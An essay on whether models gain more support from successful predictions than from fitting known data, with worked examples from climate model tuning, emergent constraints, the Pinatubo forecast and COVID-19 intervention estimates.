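A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of past data. Suppose weekly hospital admissions really rise by 10 each week, but reporting errors shift each count by up to three. One analyst fits a straight line to the first five weeks by choosing two numbers. Another fits the curve a + bt + ct² + dt³ + et⁴, which has five adjustable numbers and can therefore pass exactly through any five weekly counts.

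| Week | True admissions | Reported | Straight line | Five-number curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 112 | 110 | 112 |
| 2 | 120 | 117 | 120 | 117 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 130 | 133 |
| 4 | 140 | 138 | 140 | 138 |
| 5 | 150 | 151 | 150 | 151 |
| 6 | 160 | | 160 | 232 |
| 7 | 170 | | 170 | 482 |

The curve fits the reported counts perfectly because it treats the reporting errors as part of the pattern, so its forecasts are useless. Statisticians call this overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that overfitting is the only thing wrong with building a model to fit known data. In one of their examples, a woman measures her desk, reads 150 cm off the tape and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 cm wide. She built her hypothesis to fit the measurement, but the measurement still supports it very well.

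One common check against overfitting is the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes a model for each adjustable parameter. An extra parameter improves the model's score only if it makes the observed data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Hitchcock and Sober argue that once we know a model has passed such a check, a successful prediction is no stronger evidence for it than a fit to the same data. If modellers don't disclose the model or how they chose it, a successful prediction is useful evidence that they did not overfit.

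Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, answer that scientists are seldom so well informed. Scientists often cannot tell whether the assumptions behind the Akaike criterion hold, so a prediction that comes true is a valuable extra check. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, thinks collecting more data is often the better remedy, since overfitting almost disappears with 200 independent observations and five reasonably strong predictors. That is fair for many sciences, but a century of global temperatures is a single curve in which each year resembles the one before, and researchers cannot observe the same century again to get more data.

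### Worrall's objection to using data twice

The philosopher John Worrall has a different objection, which would apply even without overfitting. A general theory often leaves some numbers unspecified, and scientists use data to set them. Worrall argues that these data support the resulting version of the theory over its other versions, but do not support the general theory itself.

His favourite example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. They can't then also cite those bands as evidence that light is a wave. But once the wavelength is fixed, the theory predicts the pattern for a single slit, and if the observed pattern matches, that does support the theory.

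Under this rule, modellers who set the cooling from aerosols so that their model reproduces twentieth-century warming cannot then cite that warming as evidence for the model. The IPCC's 2013 report likewise said that the quantities modellers tune "cannot be used in model evaluation". Steele and Werndl (2016) quote this passage to dispute it in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*.

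### The Bayesian reply: a likelihood ratio has no dates in it

Steele and Werndl had set out the opposing case in their 2013 paper. They start from Bayes' theorem, which tells us how evidence should change our confidence in two rival models:

(odds after the data) = (probability of the data under model 1) / (probability of the data under model 2) × (odds before the data)

The fraction in the middle is the likelihood ratio. It does not depend on when researchers collected the data or whether modellers used them for tuning. A model with adjustable numbers is a family of versions, one for each setting of those numbers. The probability of the data under that model is the average of their probabilities under each version, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand.

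Their two-model example compares a straight line, αt + β, with a curve, αt² + β, where α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each model has 16 versions. Suppose all the versions start out equally plausible, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7. If S is the sum of a version's squared errors, the probability of the data under that version is proportional to e^(−S/2).

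| Version | Values at times 1, 2, 3 | S | e^(−S/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, α = 2, β = 1 | 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Line, α = 1, β = 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Line, α = 2, β = 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Curve, α = 1, β = 1 | 2, 5, 10 | 10 | 0.007 |
| Average of all 16 lines | | | 0.110 |
| Average of all 16 curves | | | 0.0004 |

The line fits the three measurements best when α = 2 and β = 1. The same measurements support the line over the curve by about 250 to 1. Using them both to tune the line and to compare it with the curve involves no mistake in the arithmetic.

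The average also penalises flexibility. If the line's α and β could each be any whole number from 1 to 40, it would have 1,600 versions, nearly all of them far from the data. Its best version would fit as well as before, but the average would drop to 0.0011, and the line's advantage over the curve would fall from about 250 to about 2.5. A model that could have matched almost anything gets little credit for matching what happened, which is much of what critics of tuning want.

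In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl (2016) work through a special case where Worrall's rule holds exactly. Two models each have three adjustable numbers and allow no error. Three measurements fix the numbers in both models, but favour neither, because either model could be made to fit them. A fourth measurement gives 10. One of the tuned models predicts 10, while the other predicts about 11.1 and is refuted. Real models usually allow for error and cannot match every possible record, so the data used to tune them can also count for or against them.

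Modellers can still wrongly count the same evidence twice. A detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an expensive earring at the scene gains no further reason for suspicion by citing the earring again. In the example of the line and the curve, making the same mistake would mean multiplying 250 by itself, which gives odds of more than 60,000 to 1. Climate modellers risk this mistake because they have long known roughly how much the world has warmed. If that knowledge already influenced which models they find plausible, they cannot use the warming record again to justify more confidence in those models.

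Climate scientists often use the same data to tune a model and to test it, without objection. Steele and Werndl describe a study in which Stone and colleagues used temperatures from 1940 to 2005 to estimate how strongly the climate had responded to greenhouse gases, sulphate pollution, volcanoes and the sun. Stone and colleagues then concluded from the same temperatures that the best explanation includes all of these except the sun. Steele and Werndl accept this double-counting but think the conclusion is slightly too strong, because the data ruled out explanations that omit greenhouse gases, sulphates or volcanoes but did not rule out a contribution from the sun.

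The Bayesian argument seems logically sound, but it is hard to apply to a large climate model. Calculating the average would require running the model with every plausible setting of its uncertain parameters, and simulating even one century takes a great deal of computing. The ratio also compares only the models that somebody has written down. Odds of 250 to 1 for the line over the curve do not show that the line is true, because a third model might do better than both. Steele and Werndl acknowledge that this is a serious difficulty for climate models, since nobody can list all the alternatives.

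### Hiding part of the data

An easier check is to tune a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. In the most common form of cross-validation, analysts leave out one measurement, tune the model to all the others, predict the missing one and record the error. They repeat this for every measurement and then average the errors.

Steele and Werndl's example has six measurements of a quantity z, each taken at known values of x and y. One model uses both x and y to calculate z, and a simpler one uses only x. (The paper prints two of the z values as 199, but its results follow only if they are 190.)

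| | Model with x and y | Model with x only |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when fitted to all six measurements | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Average error when predicting a left-out measurement | 19.0 | 13.8 |

The larger model fits slightly better and predicts much worse, because it mostly used y to fit noise. Analysts then tune the preferred model to all six measurements, each of which has already served as a test. Cross-validation thus gives a special role to data that a model has not seen, as Worrall would like, but it breaks his rule against using data twice.

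Cross-validation assumes that the measurements are independent and come from the same source, and neither is true of an epidemic curve. In the imaginary town, averaging weeks 4 and 6 to estimate week 5 gives 16,244 infections, 11 per cent below the true 18,157, and requires no knowledge of epidemics. Forecasting week 6 by continuing the growth from week 4 to week 5 gives 26,764, which is 33 per cent too high. Leaving out single weeks therefore makes a model look better than it will be in use. Leaving out whole seasons, or everything after a certain date, is a better test. Climate projections have a worse problem, because no part of the instrumental record has carbon dioxide levels as high as those expected for 2100.

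### New data and old data that nobody used

Evidence can be unseen because it did not exist when modellers built the model, or because it existed but they did not use it to build or tune the model. Philosophers call the second kind use-novel. The standard example is the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before Einstein explained it. Many philosophers think it counts in favour of his theory as a prediction would, because he did not build the theory to fit it. Worrall also denies that timing matters in itself. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that a rival account that appears to give weight to timing is at best a less well formulated version of his own.

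Use-novel evidence, meaning data that played no part in building a model, matters a great deal for climate models because new data take decades to accumulate. But Douglas and Magnus point out that it is much easier to check when a prediction appeared than what its makers had in mind. A modeller who knows that the world warmed by about 0.7 °C in the twentieth century may reject a setting that gives 2 °C without thinking of this as tuning. Epidemic forecast hubs remove this doubt by recording when each forecast was submitted.

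Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that fitting a hypothesis to existing data has one advantage, which is that nobody can have altered the data to suit a hypothesis that came later. He applies this to climate tuning, where even a determined sceptic could not reasonably claim that someone had faked the observations to agree with a model that was tuned to them afterwards. This is a good reason to trust the data, but not the model's physics. The advantage disappears when researchers revise a record after comparing it with models, as they did with the coldest nights of the year, and a suspicious reader would then have to check whether the revision was sound.

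### When nobody can see why a model works

The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined two people who each state the results of 100 coin tosses. One watches 99 tosses, reports them correctly and guesses the last. The other writes down all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person's prediction for the last toss more. A reliable way of predicting coin tosses is very improbable, but 99 lucky guesses in a row are even less probable, with a chance of about 1 in 600 billion billion billion.

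The advance prediction is valuable here because we can't see how the person made it. Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. The person who only watched the tosses now seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern and use it to predict the next toss. Many philosophers therefore hold weak predictivism, the view that a correct prediction counts for more only when it is a sign of some other merit that we cannot check directly.

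Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, argues that climate models meet the conditions for weak predictivism. In Syrjänen's account of the argument, which Frisch developed further in 2015, the conditions are that modellers have tuned the model and that it is too complicated for anyone to tell why it matches the data. A climate model's code may be public, but thousands of processes interact when it runs. A match with past warming could mean that the model represents clouds and oceans well or that errors in one cancel errors in the other, as happened in several models from the 1970s.

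Suppose, for illustration, that half of all tuned models match past warming because their physics is about right, and the other half because their errors cancel. All of them were tuned to match, so the match can't show which models are sound and which are lucky. Researchers then test the models on something they weren't tuned to match, and 80 per cent of the sound models pass, compared with 30 per cent of the lucky ones. Sound models that pass make up 40 per cent of all the models, and lucky models that pass make up 15 per cent, so 73 per cent of the models that pass are sound.

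This is an ordinary Bayesian calculation, and Frisch offers a Bayesian version of his thesis. Sound models are no more likely than lucky ones to match the warming they were tuned to, but they are about 2.7 times as likely to match the untuned quantity. Steele and Werndl are therefore right that data used for tuning can in principle still count as evidence, and Frisch is right that for climate models a match with untuned data is usually stronger evidence.

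Syrjänen accepts the argument but thinks the gain is modest, because a successful prediction doesn't show why the model succeeded. Modellers set the model's uncertain parameters under present conditions, and the same settings may work badly with much more carbon dioxide in the air. Syrjänen would put more weight on experiments that trace a success to particular parts of a model. That would be better evidence, but researchers often cannot get it for a whole climate model.

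### What climate modellers actually tune

*Tuning in to climate models* (Gavin Schmidt, 2016) reports a survey of modelling groups by Hourdin and colleagues. Almost every group tuned the balance between energy arriving at and leaving the top of the atmosphere, usually by adjusting uncertain numbers in the treatment of clouds. They do this to keep the simulated climate from drifting. If it gains 1 watt per square metre for no physical reason, the two-layer model implies that its surface will warm by about 0.5 °C within a few decades, which is most of the warming of the twentieth century.

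Some groups used flux corrections, artificial flows of heat or water that keep the simulated climate from drifting, but two-thirds disagreed with the practice. About half left changes over time out of their tuning so that they could use them as a test. The rest did not, so anyone who cites a match with past warming in a model's favour should first find out how its makers tuned it.

Schmidt, a climate modeller, was responding to an article in *Science* by Paul Voosen, which reported that modellers had tuned nearly every model "precisely" to the twentieth-century record. Schmidt pointed out that models from about 2011 simulated between 0.25 and 1.17 °C of warming from 1900 to 1999, while the world warmed by about 0.7 °C. Internal variability could explain only one or two tenths of a degree of that spread. If modellers had tuned precisely to the observed warming, their simulations would have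 come much closer to it.

The spread does not rule out looser tuning, though. Julia Hargreaves wrote in a comment on the post that, during her time in Japan, modellers at most threw out a version whose historical run was embarrassingly bad, because such runs took too much computing to repeat many times. Schmidt also mentions a group in Hamburg that adjusted its model to avoid a warming of 7 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide, which he considers justified because other evidence rules out so high a value. Choices like these make a rough match with past warming more likely, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be without them.

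Tuning matters most when it hides a difference that will show up later. Suppose that greenhouse gases added 2.3 watts per square metre over the twentieth century. Two groups use the two-layer model's rule for early warming, F / (λ + γ), and set the aerosol forcing so that their models warm by exactly 0.7 °C:

| | Less sensitive model | More sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| λ, extra heat lost to space per degree | 1.13 | 0.91 |
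| Aerosol forcing needed to match 0.7 °C | −1.00 | −1.15 |
| Later warming, with 5 watts from greenhouse gases and no aerosols | 2.7 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide | 3.1 °C | 3.8 °C |

The two models in the table differ by only 0.15 in aerosol forcing, far less than the uncertainty about it, but by 0.7 °C in eventual warming. Steele and Werndl describe a study that began with a possible range of 0 to −3 for the forcing and, after comparing models with temperatures, could narrow it only to between 0 and −1.5. Both models in the table fit the century perfectly, so the fit cannot help anyone choose between them. Data from a period when aerosol pollution fell would help, because the models' results then begin to differ.

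### Flaxman and Soltesz: a good fit can credit the wrong cause

The same problem arose with one of the most cited results of the pandemic. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) tuned a model to the daily deaths reported by 11 European countries up to 4 May 2020. They worked backwards from deaths to infections and assumed that transmission changed only on the dates when governments introduced any of five kinds of measure, including school closures, bans on public events and lockdowns. The model fitted the deaths well, and the researchers concluded that lockdowns had cut transmission by about 81 per cent, that the other measures had done much less, and that all the measures together had prevented about three million deaths.

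The estimate of three million deaths averted is the difference between the roughly 130,000 deaths that occurred and the number in a model run in which transmission never changed. The 11 countries have about 375 million people. If about 1 per cent of infected people die, more than 80 per cent of the population would have had to catch the virus by early May to produce three million deaths. The estimate therefore assumes that nobody would have become more careful without orders, which Report 9 had called unlikely. A close fit to the deaths that occurred does not test that assumption.

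In their reply, *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) reran the original code and found that slightly different assumptions shifted the estimated effect from lockdowns to other measures. They accepted that the measures had slowed the virus but doubted that the data could show how much each had contributed. For example, transmission also fell in Sweden, which had no lockdown, and the model attributed most of the fall to a ban on public events, a measure it had found to have little effect elsewhere.

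The imaginary town shows why this happens. Suppose that in week 4 the council bans events and closes workplaces on the same day, and contacts halve, so that infections fall to 5,866 by week 6. The closures may have done everything, the ban may have done everything, or each may have cut contacts by about 29 per cent, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about a half. All three explanations fit the record perfectly. If the council reopens workplaces after week 6 and keeps the ban, they give very different numbers for week 7:

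| Explanation | Infections in week 7 after workplaces reopen |
|---|---|
| Closures did everything | 6,893 |
| Each measure did half the work | 4,874 |
| The ban did everything | 3,447 |

Keeping both measures in place would give 3,447 infections under every explanation. A forecast made on that condition could be right every week without showing which measure was working, so a successful prediction would be no better here than a good fit. To find out, the council needs a test for which the explanations predict different results. It could lift one measure at a time, or compare its infections with those in towns that introduced the two measures weeks apart. Flaxman and colleagues had little of that kind of variation, because most of the 11 governments introduced their measures within two or three weeks of one another in March 2020.

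## Judging a model before the outcome is known

A town council that reopens workplaces learns within weeks which explanation was wrong, but anyone who publishes a warming projection today must wait decades for a comparable answer. Governments have to decide on sea walls and emissions targets before then.

### How long a warming trend takes to show

Suppose the world is warming by 0.2 °C per decade. Internal variability scatters single years around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and on average half of each year's departure carries over into the next year. An analyst fits a straight line to the record. In 95 per cent of cases the fitted trend will lie within these margins of the true one:

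| Years of data | Margin (°C per decade) | Range of fitted trends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.30 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| 15 | ±0.17 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| 20 | ±0.12 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| 30 | ±0.07 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| 50 | ±0.03 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

After ten years the record could show slight cooling or warming at more than twice the true rate, so a ten-year check is a weak test of a model. The margin of error in the trend falls below the warming rate after about 14 years. After about 23 years it falls below 0.1 °C per decade, which is the error of a model that warms 50 per cent too fast. Even then the record would rule out that model only about half the time, because the fitted trend is as likely to be above the true one as below it.

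Over longer periods the swings matter much less. Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* that swings in the Pacific lowered the warming trend from 1981 to 2017 by about 0.02 °C per decade and swings in the Atlantic raised it by about 0.01. The observed trend was about 0.19 °C per decade.

Warming from 2011 to 2025 was around 0.4 °C per decade, just outside the table's 15-year range. That fits the evidence that the underlying rate has risen, though picking the fastest 15 years of a long record is likely to give a high number.

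### What a track record attaches to

Modelling groups run a new coordinated round of simulations every six to seven years (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*), so a model is about three generations old by the time its projection can be checked against 23 years of data. Hansen's 1988 model had physics from the early 1980s, nine layers of air and grid boxes of 8 by 10 degrees, roughly 900 by 1,100 km at the equator. Nobody would use it for a projection now, so its score is useful only if it helps us judge other models.

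The projections made since 1970 came from very different models, some only a few equations long. All of the models used the energy balance, so their record on warming per unit of forcing is mainly evidence for that physics. The record also supports a current model that gets the energy balance right, but only in its projections of global temperature and not in its treatment of rainfall.

A model can also gain credibility from its earlier versions, because modellers usually build a new version on the previous one. Parker explains that the new version corrects some errors in the code, adds processes and often has a finer grid, so if it still projects similar changes, the old version's crudeness probably did not distort its projections much. However, several models in CMIP6, the round from about 2020, responded more strongly to carbon dioxide than any model in the previous round, so a good record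 for earlier versions does not guarantee that the newest one is sound.

Epidemic forecasters can check their forecasts every week, but the results largely repeat one another. The 79 weeks of COVID-19 death forecasts that Cramer and colleagues scored contain only about three large national waves. If 27 models were all exactly as good as the no-change baseline, and each had an even chance of beating it in each wave, about three of them would beat it in all three waves by luck.

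A new variant can also make the record irrelevant. A model fitted to the ratio of deaths to reported cases during the Delta wave would have forecast too many deaths from Omicron, which killed a smaller share of the people it infected. Teams also revise their models between waves, so a record may be better evidence about a team than about any set of equations. The Forecast Hub's record is for a procedure, taking the median of the forecasts teams submit, which may be why it has lasted. A similar ensemble also did fairly well when influenza forecasting resumed.

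### A volcano as a test

Volcanoes sometimes provide a faster test of climate models. Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991 and put a haze of sulphuric acid droplets into the stratosphere, where they reflected sunlight. Using data from a meeting that September, Hansen's group estimated that the forcing would be about 1.7 times that of the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. They put this forcing into the model they had used for the 1988 scenarios.

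Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992), in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, forecast that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992. They expected the cooling to outweigh the warming from a developing El Niño, and record warmth to return later in the 1990s. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in the journal *Science*, puts the predicted cooling at about half a degree. Before the outcome was known, Hansen told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*, that the eruption was "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate.

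The forecast did well overall but got some details wrong. In *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, David Parker and colleagues found surface cooling of up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992. Discover (1994) put the coolest point late in 1992, as forecast, and reported a gradual recovery in 1993. By 1998 the world had set new temperature records. In *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (1996), Hansen's group reported that the model's surface cooling was somewhat too strong and that its warming of the stratosphere ended too soon. The model also did not fully reproduce the warm winters in parts of the northern continents.

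This was a true forecast, published before the outcome, from a model that nobody had tuned to the event. It tested whether the model converted a known forcing into roughly the right temperature change at roughly the right speed. Unfortunately, it says little about how much the world will eventually warm. To see why, give the two-layer model a forcing of −4 watts per square metre that shrinks by 63 per cent a year:

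| Heat lost to space per degree (λ) | Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Peak cooling after the eruption |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75 | 0.6 °C | 0.21 °C |
| 1.13 | 3.1 °C | 0.34 °C |
| 0.91 | 3.8 °C | 0.36 °C |

The haze clears before the surface has had time to respond fully, so the last two rows differ by only a hundredth of a degree or two. Hansen's group put the uncertainty in the average cooling after five large eruptions at 0.05 to 0.1 °C, because the climate varies so much on its own.

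In 2005 David Douglass and Robert Knox claimed that the cooling after Pinatubo implied an eventual warming of only 0.6 °C per doubling of CO₂. Wigley, Ammann and colleagues (2005) replied in *Comment on "Climate forcing by the volcanic eruption of Mount Pinatubo"* that the analysis was flawed. In the two-layer model, a climate with such low sensitivity (first row) would have cooled about half as much as the real one did. The eruption is therefore decent evidence against very low sensitivity, but it barely helps in choosing between 3.1 and 3.8 °C.

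### Ancient climates

Ancient climates avoid this problem because they lasted for thousands of years, long enough for the deep ocean to adjust. At the coldest part of the last ice age, the world was about 5 to 7 °C colder than in the nineteenth century. Lower greenhouse gas levels and large, bright ice sheets gave a forcing of very roughly −8 watts per square metre. Dividing the cooling by the size of this forcing, then multiplying by the 3.45 watts per square metre that a doubling of carbon dioxide adds, gives an eventual warming of 2.2 to 3.0 °C per doubling. If the forcing could have been anywhere from −6 to −10, the range widens to between 1.7 and 4.0 °C.

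The range of estimates for ice age cooling is still narrow enough to expose a bad model. When researchers simulated the ice age with CESM2, an American CMIP6 model with high climate sensitivity, the model's global temperature fell by more than 11 °C, much more than in an earlier version.

Testing a model against the ice age has two weaknesses. No one measured temperatures then, so scientists infer them from evidence such as the chemistry of shells in ocean mud. And a planet with ice sheets over Canada and Scandinavia may lose heat to space differently from a planet warming beyond today's climate, so even a perfect ice-age simulation could give the wrong λ for 2100.

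### Emergent constraints and the models that ran too hot

Researchers can also use the differences between models instead of waiting for the outcome. They look for something observable today that varies from model to model in step with a future quantity, draw a line through the models' values, and read off the future value that corresponds to the real observation. The result is called an emergent constraint.

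The future quantity is often the transient climate response (TCR), which is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year for 70 years. Suppose that three models warm by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30 °C per decade from 1981 on, and that their TCRs are 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6 °C. All three lie on the line

TCR = 0.2 + 8 × trend

An observed trend of 0.19 then gives a TCR of 1.72 °C. If the observed trend could be off by 0.03, the TCR could be off by 0.24 °C.

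Tokarska and colleagues tested the CMIP6 models against past warming. Of the 29 models available, 10 had an eventual warming above 4.5 °C per doubling of CO2, the top of the range that the IPCC then considered likely. The choice of period mattered because greenhouse gases have warmed the world since 1850 while aerosols have cooled it, so a model can match the total warming by overestimating both effects. Some models did roughly that, with little warming until 1980 and too much afterwards. From 1981 to 2014, however, changes in aerosols lowered the simulated trend by only about 0.01 °C per decade, so the trend mostly shows the response to greenhouse gases.

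Seven of the ten very sensitive models had warmed at a rate inconsistent with the observations, even allowing for internal variability. The models' trends also correlated well with their TCRs (0.74, where 1 would be a perfect line), which gave these results:

| | All CMIP6 models | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| TCR, median | 1.95 °C | 1.60 °C |
| TCR, likely range | 1.55–2.55 °C | 1.20–1.99 °C |
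| Warming by 2081–2100 under very high emissions, relative to 1850–1900, median | 4.69 °C | 4.15 °C |

The same procedure barely changed the projections of the previous round, so the problem was specific to CMIP6. Tokarska and colleagues also removed each model's global trend and looked only at the regional pattern. The models with the highest TCR exaggerated the extra warming of the Arctic and the land, which makes the main correlation less likely to be an accident.

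A correlation across models can arise by chance. An earlier constraint, based on the Pinatubo eruption, used nine models from about 2004. Those that cooled more for a given loss of sunlight also had higher eventual warming, and the IPCC drew on this result in 2021. *Climate Response to the Mt. Pinatubo Eruption Does Not Constrain Climate Sensitivity* (2023) repeated the analysis with 543 model runs instead of the original 23 and found no significant correlation, so the first result may well have been due to chance.

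A constraint based on recent warming also depends on that warming being typical. When Tokarska and colleagues used the trend to 2017 instead of 2014, the median TCR rose from 1.60 to 1.71 °C, because swings in the Pacific had held back warming more over the shorter period. A more serious worry is that the eastern tropical Pacific has warmed much less than the models simulate. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* that such patterns have held back global warming and biased constraints of this kind. If the eastern Pacific starts to catch up, the world will warm faster than the constrained models project, and some of the hot models may look less wrong.

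I would still expect most of them to be too hot, because the ice age points the same way.

 Ancient climates are separate evidence, with different weaknesses, so an error in the Pacific would not explain both results.

The choice of test matters as much as the data. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights 37 CMIP6 models by how well each one fits observed past temperatures. If the fit covers the whole record since 1850, this method favours models whose errors in aerosols and sensitivity cancel out, and it risks counting the same evidence twice where modellers had already tuned to that record.

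### How the IPCC weighted its projections

Until 2021 the IPCC usually weighted all models equally. It fitted a bell curve to the latest models' results, took the central 90 per cent, and described that range only as "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66 per cent, to allow for errors that the models share. Parker gives a scientific reason for equal weighting, that it is hard to show that one model is better than another for a given projection, and a political one, that giving a model less weight can mean singling out a country's flagship model.

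In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected global temperature by averaging the ranges from three studies that gave hot CMIP6 models less weight, including the one by Tokarska and colleagues. It then averaged the result with the range from a much simpler model whose settings agreed with observations. Under very high emissions, the three studies' average range was 2.3 to 4.6 °C of warming by 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014. The IPCC's final range was 2.4 to 4.8 °C, which it called "very likely", meaning a chance of at least 90 per cent.

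It did the same for ocean warming and sea level, but found no equally robust method for other quantities. A map of future rainfall could therefore still include the hot models at full weight. Tokarska and colleagues sensibly suggest using these models to study how extremes change per degree of warming. A model that reaches 3 °C twenty years too early may still simulate a 3 °C world fairly well.

### What CMIP7 changes

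The next round, CMIP7, is under way. *Guest post* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), written by scientists who help to run it, describes several changes that affect testing. Historical runs will extend to 2021, and may later reach 2025, so they will include some of the recent rapid warming. The CMIP6 runs stopped at 2014. A new tool will also compare models with observations much faster. But the hot models did well on broad comparisons, so the speed will help only if the tool includes narrow tests like the 1981–2014 trend.

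Many models will now start from carbon dioxide emissions and calculate how much stays in the air. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) describes a plan to run most scenarios this way where possible. Future assessors can then score a model's carbon cycle along with its climate, instead of treating a wrong concentration as an error in the model's inputs.

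The new scenarios lead to 1.6 to 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C for the previous set. Hausfather attributes the lower top end to emissions, since a century dominated by coal is no longer plausible. The lower top end does not mean that scientists are more certain about how the climate responds. The scenario closest to current policies reaches 2.9 °C in 2100, with a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150.

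EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) describes a seminar on 16 November 2026 where scientists presented early results, but it is too soon to say whether this generation of models also includes some that run hot.

### Does agreement among models add confidence?

Parker has argued that even when nearly all models project the same change, it is often unjustified to treat their agreement as independent confirmation. The models leave out some of the same processes and share some of the same simplifications, so they may all be wrong together. Modelling centres also submit close variants of the same model, so a few dozen models may be equivalent to only about a dozen independent ones.

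Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement can be strong evidence even when the models are poor and closely related, provided the question has a yes-or-no answer. In his example, ten models all indicate that a hypothesis is true. Each is only 1.5 times as likely to do so if the hypothesis really is true, and shared errors explain the agreement five times as well as the truth does. The evidence then favours the hypothesis by

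1.5¹⁰ / 5 = 57.7 / 5 = 11.5

Someone who began with even odds should now be about 92 per cent confident. Dethier thinks these assumptions are pessimistic, because if a group of models agreed more readily on falsehoods than on truths, researchers would have noticed when they tested the models against observations.

The answer depends heavily on the factor of five. If shared errors explained the agreement 58 times as well, the ten models would add nothing, and nobody can measure that number for the climate of 2080. Most models share the same wrong pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific, and researchers needed decades of observations to be sure of the error. This does not refute Dethier, who allows for specific evidence against the models, but it suggests that such evidence can arrive late.

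Parker's *Climate Science* uses agreement more modestly, to check the models themselves. If ten independent models are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least nine of them will agree in 74 per cent of cases. If each is no better than a coin toss, that happens in only 2 per cent. Frequent near-unanimity therefore rules out coin-tossing. It does not rule out models that are wrong 90 per cent of the time, which agree just as often, so we need some other reason to think the models are not systematically wrong. Current models also tend to agree on questions that scientists could already answer, so the argument is least useful on the questions where people most want it.

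The two philosophers hold similar views on one point, that agreement among models cannot show how wide a range to plan for. If every model's estimate of the eventual warming per doubling of CO2 falls between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, then every estimate also falls between 1 and 5 °C, and agreement gives no reason to prefer the narrower range. An engineer choosing the height of a wall has to decide how wide a range to plan for. Dethier advises using the spread of the models' results and ordinary statistics, which is roughly what the constrained projections do.

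### A much warmer world

Nearly all of these tests come from a world that was colder than today's or no more than about 1.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Take the two-layer model with λ at 1.13, and a second version that is identical up to 1.5 °C of warming. Beyond that point, each further degree sends only 0.8 watts per square metre back to space, perhaps because some clouds thin out. Both versions give the same warming since 1981, the same cooling after Pinatubo and the same ice age. Under a forcing of 5 watts per square metre they differ:

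| | Warming while the deep ocean is still cold | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| λ stays at 1.13 | 2.7 °C | 4.4 °C |
| λ falls to 0.8 beyond 1.5 °C | 2.9 °C | 5.6 °C |

An emergent constraint could reveal the difference only if some of the models already included the change in λ. Tokarska and colleagues acknowledge that processes missing from all the models could make the true uncertainty wider than their method suggests.

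Ancient warm periods are the only direct evidence about such changes. In the best-studied one, about three million years ago, the world was roughly 2.5 to 4 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. That range is wider than the 1.2 °C gap between the two versions, and the air then held no more carbon dioxide than it does now, so the period is weak evidence of how the Earth would respond to a forcing of 5 watts.
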